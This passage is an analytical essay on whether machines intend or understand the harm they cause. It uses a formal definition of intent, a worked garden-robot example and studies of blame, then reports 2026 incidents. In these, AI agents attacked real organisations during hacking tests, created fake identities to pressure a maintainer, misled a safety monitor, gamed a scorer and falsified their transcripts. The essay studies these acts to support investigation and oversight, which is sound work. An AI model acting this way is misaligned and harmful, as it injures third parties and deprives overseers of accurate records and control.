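1. There is a set $\mathbf{Y} \supseteq \mathbf{O}$ and, for each $Y \in \mathbf{Y}$, a set of settings $\mathbf{w}^Y \subseteq dom(\mathbf{E})$, with $\mathbf{e} \in \bigcap_{O \in \mathbf{O}} \mathbf{w}^O$.
2. There is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi} \in REF(\pi)$ such that

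$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}\right], \quad \text{where } \mathbf{W} = \{\mathbf{w}^Y\}_{Y \in \mathbf{Y}}.$$

3. No proper subsets of $\mathbf{Y}$ and any $\mathbf{w}^Y$ satisfy the inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the value the agent expects from its actual policy, $\pi$. The right side is the value it expects from a different policy if the outcomes in $\mathbf{Y}$ still turn out as they would have under $\pi$, at least in the settings listed in $\mathbf{W}$. If the right side is at least as large, the agent no longer needs $\pi$. So an agent intended an effect if it would lose its reason for the act once that effect was guaranteed anyway.

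Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not burn the garage if the money were coming anyway. He would still burn it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car. He is still culpable for the car because he knew the fire would destroy it, which puts him in the Code's second grade. Similarly, someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance is a murderer even if they gain nothing from the passengers' deaths. The definition covers only purpose, so the other grades have to be settled separately.

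Sometimes a person has several reasons for one act. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good and to save tax, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. The set $\mathbf{Y}$ allows all three to count as intended together. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the third condition excludes this from what she intended, because the other three reasons are enough to explain her gift.

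The definition also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would stop resisting if nobody could switch it off. An agent can therefore intend a harm as a step towards something else without being malicious in the sense used so far. An ignorant machine cannot intend the harm it does, because the causal model represents the agent's beliefs, and an agent does not intend an effect that it does not believe it can influence.

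### Three robots in a garden

In an invented case that illustrates the definition, a garden robot can either spray pests or pick them off by hand. In garden A, spraying yields a net value of 8 and hand-picking yields 5. In garden B, which has fewer pests, spraying yields 4 and hand-picking still yields 5. Spraying kills the garden's bees with probability 0.9, and hand-picking never does.

The robots differ in what they believe and in the weight they give to dead bees. The ignorant robot counts dead bees as −6 but believes the spray cannot kill bees. The indifferent robot knows the true probability that it will kill them but gives dead bees a weight of 0. The malicious robot also knows the true probability and counts dead bees as +6. Each robot chooses the action with the higher expected value. Each cell below gives the robot's expected value for spraying, then for hand-picking.

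| Robot | Garden A | Garden A, once told about the bees | Garden B | Garden B, if the bees are sure to die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Sprays (8, 5) | Hand-picks (2.6, 5) | Hand-picks (4, 5) | Hand-picks (−2, −1) |
| Indifferent | Sprays (8, 5) | Sprays (8, 5) | Hand-picks (4, 5) | Hand-picks (4, 5) |
| Malicious | Sprays (13.4, 5) | Sprays (13.4, 5) | Sprays (9.4, 5) | Hand-picks (10, 11) |

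Someone who watches only garden A sees three robots spraying and cannot distinguish them. Telling the robots about the bees identifies the ignorant one, whose expected value from spraying falls to 8 − 0.9 × 6 = 2.6. Moving them to garden B identifies the malicious one, because only that robot sprays where spraying is bad gardening.

The last column applies the test of the lost reason. In garden B, spraying has an expected value of 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4 for the malicious robot. If the bees were certain to die whatever it did, spraying would be worth 10 and hand-picking 11, so it would pick by hand. Ward and colleagues' inequality instead fixes the bees' fate as it would have been under spraying, with a one-in-ten chance of survival. Hand-picking is then worth 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4, against 9.4 for spraying. Both versions imply that the robot was spraying to kill the bees.

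In garden A the same robot is harder to detect. It keeps spraying even if someone guarantees that the bees will die, because spraying is still worth 14 and hand-picking 11. Like Alice, the robot has more than one reason to act, and it loses its motive only if someone also guarantees the better harvest. An investigator who guaranteed only the bees' death in garden A would see all three robots keep spraying and might wrongly clear the malicious one.

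Ward and colleagues also have a version of their definition that outside observers can test by fixing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. This version agrees with the one based on beliefs if the agent always makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only when that leaves it strictly better off. Real systems don't fully meet these conditions, and when Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, one change to the prompt may have altered the model's beliefs or priorities as well as the outcome.

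A single observation also leaves much open. A robot that counts dead bees as −2 cares about them a little, yet once told the truth it still sprays in garden A, because 8 − 1.8 is more than 5. To distinguish it from the indifferent robot, one would have to lower the benefit of spraying. At 5.5, the indifferent robot would still spray and the mildly concerned one would stop. Similarly, a robot that counts dead bees as +1 is malicious but hand-picks in garden B, where spraying is worth only 4.9 to it.

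On the Code's scale, the malicious robot acts with purpose. The indifferent robot is probably reckless, because a 90 per cent chance is well short of practical certainty, though a court would still have to decide whether three units of extra value justified the risk. Whether the ignorant robot was negligent depends on facts outside the calculation, such as whether the bottle of spray carried a warning.

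The sanctions that Arbel and colleagues propose would also affect the robots differently. Suppose a robot were fined 4 units for dead bees. In garden A, spraying would then be worth 4.4 to the indifferent robot, so it would switch to hand-picking without caring any more about bees. Spraying would be worth 9.8 to the malicious robot, so it would still spray. The ignorant robot would spray too, because it expects no dead bees and therefore no fine.

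### How people blame machines

Jurors' own idea of intention does not always match the formal one. Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme. Some participants heard that the programme would harm the environment and others that it would help. In both versions the chairman says that he does not care about the environment. Of those who heard about harm, 82 per cent said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of the others said he had helped it intentionally. The chairman is as indifferent as the second garden robot, and by Ward and colleagues' definition he intended neither outcome, because he was after the profit.

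People seem willing to attribute guilty minds to machines as well as humans. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 participants a story about an agent that knowingly risks serious harm. The agent was a person, a group or an AI-driven robot, and the outcome was either bad or neutral. Participants gave fairly similar ratings of the act's wrongness and the agent's blame for all three agents. They also attributed recklessness and a desire to do harm to similar degrees. In case participants were speaking figuratively, Stuart and Kneer let them say that the robot "knew" only in a manner of speaking, but they were unwilling to do so.

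That result partly supports Gervais and Nay, who hold that people will attribute intention to machines whatever philosophers think of it. It does not show that these attributions are accurate. Participants read that the agent knew of the risk, whereas in a real case the machine's knowledge would be in dispute.

César Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, found a larger difference between people and machines. They presented dozens of scenarios to several thousand Americans, telling some that a person had acted and others that a machine had done the same thing. Participants rated the harm, intention and moral wrongness of each act. They tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, so a machine that causes an accident gets much less credit for a harmless aim than a person does. If jurors reason this way, they would judge the ignorant garden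 robot about as harshly as the malicious one, because both killed the bees.

In one of Stuart and Kneer's results, by contrast, participants blamed the robot less when the outcome was bad than when it was neutral. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people become wary of blaming a robot once real harm has occurred because they do not want to excuse the responsible humans. But this result concerns blame, whereas Hidalgo and colleagues asked about wrongness. The pattern they found also rests on many more scenarios, so Stuart and Kneer's result needs to be replicated in other stories before anyone relies on it.

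People sometimes excuse the humans involved when a machine causes harm. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart told 347 participants about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants blamed the system more if they thought it had recognised the risk, and they were more likely to think this when its abilities were greater. The results also suggested that participants shifted more blame from the user to the system when it was more sophisticated. A company could exploit this by advertising how much its product understands and then blaming the product when something goes wrong. Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, the same advertisement would count against the company, because a machine that could foresee the poisoning would have given its makers the means to foresee it too.

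## How can we tell whether a machine understood the harm it did?

Participants in those experiments read a story that described the machine. Investigators of a real incident have only a record of what the machine did and wrote, though sometimes they can also question the machine and run it again. In 2026, several teams had to work out from such evidence whether AI agents had known they were attacking real people.

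The most detailed attempt is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It covers four incidents in which versions of Claude, the company's family of language models, broke into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skill. In these "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions did not say which systems the models could attack, and the tests ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released models.

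### Four break-ins

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the practice target, a fictional company, without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning it called the website and its users real, but it still downloaded their records and deleted an account. It assumed that any company with that name must be part of the exercise if it could be reached from the exercise network. In three other runs of the same test, the model attacked the same company.

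Claude Mythos 5 tried to win by publishing booby-trapped software in a public code library, where it expected the fictional company to find and install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the software. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms, which install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

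The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down on schedule in the middle of the task. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into an outside organisation's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of bounds and stopped.

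An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the remaining incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It also broke into a third party's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

### The reading that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic first described three of these incidents on 30 July, six days after finding them. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) stated that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and called this belief arguably reasonable because Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. The company therefore saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. On that account, the models would have been mostly ignorant of the harm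 they did. Anthropic was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

The July report already gave some reason for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the systems it met gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered, even when strangers' machines began to install the software.

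In September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. After more thorough tests, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had leaned towards the idea of a simulation despite considerable evidence against it.

Reruns also weakened the encouraging part of the July report. When Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic does not know how closely the chances of stopping in successive stretches of ten actions are linked. If each stretch brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance, the model would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If the chances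 are closely linked, a model that misses its first opportunity may never stop.

### What the model wrote and what it answered

Anthropic's investigators began by reading each model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. This is the easiest evidence to follow, and it shows the reasons the model gave. But a model can write a bad argument as fluently as a good one, and it doesn't always write down everything that affects its choice.

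Anthropic had a language model check the record of Mythos 5's actions for dangerous conduct. This monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the talk of simulation in Mythos 5's chain of thought misled it into treating them as having no real consequences. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from the commands it had run and the pages it had opened. Each copy saw one output without the rest of the record and judged whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1 per cent of them as real (three cases), treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation,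 and not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent.

Differences in what the models were told and asked explain part of this gap. The fresh copies had not read Anthropic's false assurance that there was no internet access, and anyone who trusted it would reasonably read an ambiguous output as simulated. The copies also answered a direct question that the original model had not been told to consider. So the comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, but not how much of its failure to do so was due to bias.

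Follow-up questions give better evidence of bias. The investigators cut the record off at a chosen point, add a question from a human and collect the model's answers. When questioned at a point shortly after it had settled on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to about 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By its 250th action the figure had dropped to about 15 per cent, although the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing. Anthropic's assurance was there from the start, so it cannot explain the fall.

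The answers also depended on who the model expected to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time when asked in the ordinary way, and 27 per cent of the time when the investigators described the question as a private note that no operator would see. The model may have held back a concern when it was talking to people. But it may also have taken the offer of privacy as a hint that it had something to confess, and most of the private answers still denied any harm. Anthropic describes the effect as small and warns that the wording of a question can change the answer.

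The investigators then pressed the model on its admissions. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. Asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most. In 56 per cent of the cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm and faced the same challenge, it switched to claiming certainty that everything was simulated. In 7 per cent, it stopped or limited what it was doing. The question had made the old estimate awkward but had given the model no new evidence about the target.

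Opus 4.7 conceded more readily. It answered that the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that it had authorisation 75 per cent of the time. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. It seems to have had what it needed to reach the right answer but never to have considered the question until asked. In reruns of key moments, it questioned ownership or permission only 1.5 per cent of the time.

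### Changing the record

An investigator who doubts what a model writes can check whether its behaviour changes with the facts. One way is resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in a record, often after editing what comes before. This is the test of telling the garden robot about the bees, applied to a real system. Anthropic inserted evidence that Claude's surroundings were real, or that they were fake, and had another language model judge whether Claude still took the harmful step.

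When signs that the target was real were added just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it acted outside the practice network stayed at around 45 per cent. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at either the real library of code or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

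A model that starts to mention a possible harm in nearly every run but still goes ahead may seem indifferent. However, it may only have raised its estimate of the harm's likelihood from 2 to 15 per cent, which an agent with a moderate concern for strangers might still find too low to stop for. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need to know how likely the model thought the harm was in each run, but the model's own estimates changed when it was questioned.

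Mythos 5 did change its behaviour when the investigators added a line stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In those reruns, it never uploaded the software by its original route, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic considers it a good sign that the model avoided real targets, but is troubled that it did so only when told unambiguously that the target was real.

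Leaving a real server alone is weaker evidence of concern than it looks. A real server is unlikely to hold the flag from a simulated exercise, so a model that cared only about winning would also have a reason to leave it alone. The internal research model's behavior fits this reading. When the investigators showed it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked, but it always went on to look for other targets that might be simulated. A better test of concern would use a real target that the model could harm and that would help it win.

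Opus 4.7 nearly provided that test because it believed that a real company held the flag. The table shows how all three models responded to the edits.

| Model | How it described the target | An edit that made little or no difference | An edit that stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A registration record showing a business several years old | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
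| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Added signs that the network was real | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet, which ended the original route |
| Internal research model | A replica, until it recognised a real company | None reported | A sentence placed in its own reasoning that the situation was real |

In unedited reruns, Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the company was real barely changed the rate (67 per cent), since the model already knew this. Adding a banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading rather than tampering. Opus 4.7 therefore gave some weight to permission, but the experiment doesn't show that it gave any to the users whose data it had taken.

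Anthropic also tested whether the models carried on mainly because they had already started. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40 per cent when it had taken three. The other two models showed the same pattern, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect.

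Resampling has weaknesses that affect this result. A rerun usually starts in the middle of an attack, so the model starts with a long record of its own misconduct and may simply continue it. After that point, another Claude model simulates the network's tool outputs, and the simulation may be poor. These problems affect the absolute rates more than the comparisons between edited and unedited reruns.

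### Looking inside the network

Anthropic's remaining method examines the model's activations, the patterns of activity that each piece of text produces among the network's units, and does not depend on anything the model wrote. Anthropic used two tools to do this. A natural language autoencoder turns these patterns into a paragraph of ordinary language, and the template lens measures how closely a pattern resembles the average pattern before a given word.

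The tool's descriptions sometimes contradicted the chain of thought. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulated environment at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text raised that possibility. The template lens found patterns linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in comparable text. The model may therefore have had doubts that it did not write down.

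The evidence is weak because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and the template lens scores only one word at a time. Even an accurate description of "real" would not settle the question, because a system might need to represent a real network to call something a simulation of one. Understanding, in the sense used here, requires a representation that the system can use. The tools may have detected a representation of the real internet, but they have not shown that it affected what Mythos 5 chose to do.

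Anthropic also looked for signs of excuse-making. In 4 per cent of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was then writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the phrase may just describe the text. The company considers these results inconclusive by themselves but gives them some weight because they agree with the results of the follow-up questions.

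Of the four methods, Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the July mistake came from assuming the chain of thought was accurate, and the most informative results about Mythos 5 came from comparing what it said with its judgement of the same output in isolation, its answer to a differently worded question, or its behaviour after an edit. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

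### Between ignorance and knowledge

Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment. It calls one biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that help justify its actions. It calls the other recklessness, which it defines as a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. This definition is looser than the legal one because it does not require the model to be aware of the risk.

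A machine whose reasoning is biased is neither clearly ignorant of the harm it does nor clearly aware of it. Mythos 5 had the facts that an ignorant machine lacks, but kept interpreting them as further signs of a simulation. It decided that the security scanners were scripted actors and that a large number of real websites proved somebody had built an elaborate fake. A garden robot that reasoned this way would hear that its spray killed bees and conclude that the bees were fake. More evidence does little good if the machine interprets it with the same bias.

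It is not clear that Mythos 5 knew the truth either. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and a plain statement of the facts turned it away from its original route. It may have sincerely held a false belief that lasted because it allowed the task to continue. The internal research model's reasoning suggests the same. It classed 31 per cent of its evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy saw such signs in 66 per cent. In 75 per cent of reruns, it concluded that the internet was a replica. When questioned later, it admitted at least some bias every time.

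People do this as well, like the man who convinces himself there is no danger before he fires into the bushes. The comparison is limited, because investigators can usually name a person's motive for self-deception, whereas with a model they can only observe that its errors favour completing the task. Much of Claude's training also takes place in simulations, so concluding "this is simulated" may partly be a habit that was correct during training.

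An accurate prompt would have been enough if Mythos 5 had merely been misinformed, but if pressure to finish distorts how a model interprets evidence, the model also needs an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic tried this on the internal research model by adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns when its target went down.

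### An agent that invented people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced the same difficulty in August. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models, which AISI had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

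In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. He refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. AISI found no resulting harm.

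If a person had covered up their actions like this, it would be good evidence that they knew they had done wrong. Here it is ambiguous, because an agent that believed it was playing a hacker against simulated people would have the same reason to cover its tracks. AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. It did rule out a faulty prompt as the only explanation. The prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

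In October AISI and Anthropic revisited the incident in what AISI (2026) describes as independent analyses. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran the model through it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

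The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how investigators gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would do harm. They also edited the summary to make it clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate did not fall. None of the model's invalid arguments were that a target was real. Honest confusion should produce some mistakes in both directions, so this pattern is stronger evidence of bias than the number of mistakes.

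The finding that Mythos 5 attacked people whom it said it would harm would suggest indifference if the same copy had made both the admission and the attack. The description suggests that they came from separate continuations, in which case the copy that attacked had not answered the question about harm. The question itself may make a model consider something it would otherwise have overlooked, as happened when Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 about its authorisation. Investigators can avoid this problem by letting the same copy continue after it has answered. Anthropic did roughly that in its September challenges to Mythos 5, and the model usually took back the admission instead of stopping.

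Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic edited the agent's notes to warn it that real people might be harmed. When given before the attack began, the warning cut the rate at which the model launched it from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of reruns, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5 per cent.

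If those figures are right, a warning before the attack made a large difference in Anthropic's reruns, whereas AISI's edits to the summary made no difference in its reruns. The 13 per cent needs some caution, however, because Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, also gives 83 per cent for Mythos 5 but reports 13 per cent as the highest rate among three other models in the same position. Both could be true, or one of the reports may have mixed up two results. The low rates of stopping are consistent with the momentum effect Anthropic found in September.

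### The trouble with testing in a simulation

Rebuilding an incident as a simulation lets investigators run it hundreds of times without risk, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a model understood the harm, because a model that calls its surroundings fake is now correct. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built for its September assessment, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent respectively, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They may have held back in the other runs because they had better judgement, or because the simulation convinced them it was real.

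In 24 per cent of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 wrote that the network was real but that the people on it were bots or actors. In the others it treated the whole environment as simulated. It never took a severely harmful action while describing both the network and the people as real. AISI's results make it hard to read this as respect for real people, because the model's reasons for denying that people were real did not support that conclusion.

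According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in the October tests because training had improved them or because they had detected that they were being evaluated. The rate of harmful actions in a simulation cannot show which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that nothing is real. This is sensible for a model such as Mythos 5, which has wrongly made the same claim while acting on the real internet.

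### Agents that tampered with the evidence

In July, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit known software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Two staff members of METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had set up a shared message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

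The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could pass tasks they could not solve. They joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Unlike Mythos 5, they did not need to suppose that the internet was simulated. That makes it easier to say that they knew they were breaking the rules, but an agent can know that an action is forbidden without representing what it will do to the people affected.

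One agent did make that connection, or something close to it. In a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, it described another agent's activity against Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. Its refusal shows that an agent in this setting could recognise the attack as malicious, but not that the 700 others did, particularly since OpenAI was running more than one model.

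The agents also made the records less reliable. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they researched ways to alter or delete the transcripts. Some learned to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. Every method that Anthropic used starts from the transcript, so if an agent has falsified it, a rerun will start from events that did not happen, and a reader will be studying a false account of what the agent did.

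This tampering is clear evidence that the agents represented the scorer's likely response and acted on it. But an agent can hide something from a scorer without any idea that anybody has been hurt. Investigators who find concealment still have to establish what the machine was hiding and from whom.

### Who checks the investigators?

In its September assessment, Anthropic was judging its own products. It chose the tests, wrote the instructions for the language models that graded the results, and could not check every grade by hand. It also has a commercial interest in finding that the fault was narrow and fixable. But the assessment is more critical of Claude than the July report was, and the company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it. An outside check is therefore most needed for the reassuring conclusions, such as the claim that the incidents did not involve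 a new kind of misalignment.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. It gives METR wide access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. METR appears not to have published its findings by early November 2026. It released a report that month on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

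Another METR document from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is easy to mistake for the missing investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but they state that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

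The investigation at OpenAI shows how much the terms of access matter. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the premises and received about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. This was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so they had to paraphrase the rest. Apart from this limit and any exceptions noted in the report, they write, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter in the online discussion still called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same editorial independence as those who study transport accidents.

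A paraphrase of a machine's reasoning can lose the evidence of what it understood. The difference between "this is out of scope" and "this will hurt them" may lie in a few words, and readers cannot check a summary against words they have not seen. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to follow how an agent's reasoning changed during an incident and to ask whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. A transcript alone cannot show what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Investigators would need to rerun the model themselves, with edits they choose.

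## How could a harmful machine be made by accident?

Investigators can rerun an incident to learn what a machine tends to do, but they still have to find out how it acquired that tendency. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts the possible answers by what made a system dangerous and whether this happened before or after its makers deployed it (put it into use). The table gives one of his examples for each combination.

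| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A tester with access sabotages the software | A hacker takes over a safe system |
| By mistake | Designers choose a goal that disregards human safety | The system hears "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" |
| Environment | Astronomers extract a complete program from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit of memory that keeps the system friendly |
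| Independently | A system that keeps improving itself develops its own goals | A superhuman system discards its safeguards as errors of reasoning |

The rebel robot of fiction, which becomes self-aware and decides to destroy humanity, belongs in the bottom row. Yampolskiy calls this "probably the least likely path" to dangerous AI, but he gives no probabilities. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper, where he describes self-improvement as one of the most likely ways to build a superintelligent machine and warns that such a machine could become self-aware and free-willed along the way. The claim is easier to accept if it means that there are many other routes, most of which require no self-awareness and some of which require hardly any intelligence.

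Accidents have already produced harmful systems at very different levels of ability, from simple arithmetic to advanced language models, although Yampolskiy worries most about people who make dangerous machines on purpose. His grid leaves out whether the machine understands the harm. A misheard command and a goal that disregards safety are both mistakes, but only the second could produce a machine that understands the harm and is indifferent to it.

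### Counting the risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) adapted Yampolskiy's categories to sort risks that other writers had listed. The March 2026 edition of its database, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the risks that could be classified, 35 per cent were intentional, 35 per cent were unintentional, and 30 per cent were unclear from the sources. The most common combination, at 18 per cent, was harm that people intentionally cause with a deployed system. Harm that a deployed AI system causes unintentionally came second, at 14 per cent, and harm that it causes intentionally made up 5 per cent.

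The even split reflects how often writers listed each kind of risk. A risk that many documents repeat gets many entries, and Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks were, so the split does not mean that accidents will cause half of all AI harm. The totals also depend on which documents are included. In an earlier edition, according to MIT Sloan, AI systems caused 51 per cent of the risks and people 34 per cent, whereas the current figures are 42 and 38 per cent. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine documents added that December, including one that classifies 499 publicly reported incidents. Most of the shift probably comes from additions like these rather than a change in how AI causes harm.

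Even a perfect count would not separate indifferent machines from malicious ones. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, which includes side effects that the machine foresees but does not want. A machine that turned the Earth into paperclip factories, knowing what this would do to people, would be in the same category as one that set out to kill them.

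### A debt that nobody owed

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, did great damage with a calculation that involved no understanding. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains that, under Australian law, people on benefits report their income every fortnight and receive less when they earn more. The tax office also had income figures from employers, but these could cover a whole year. The scheme divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

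Suppose someone earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, loses their job and spends the second half on benefits with no income. They truthfully report zero for each of those 13 fortnights. If the employer's figure covers the full year, the program spreads it evenly over all 26 fortnights, at 1,000 dollars each, so the person appears to have concealed 13,000 dollars while on benefits. If the benefit was 500 dollars a fortnight and an income of 1,000 would have cancelled it, the program calculates a debt of 13 × 500 = 6,500 dollars. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises the bill to 7,150. The person owes nothing, and every figure given to the program was correct.

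The overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how such errors got through. The program first sent people a request to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not answer, it averaged their income. Many never saw the request because it went to an old address or an online account they no longer checked. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's figure because it was correct, but were not warned that the program would then average it.

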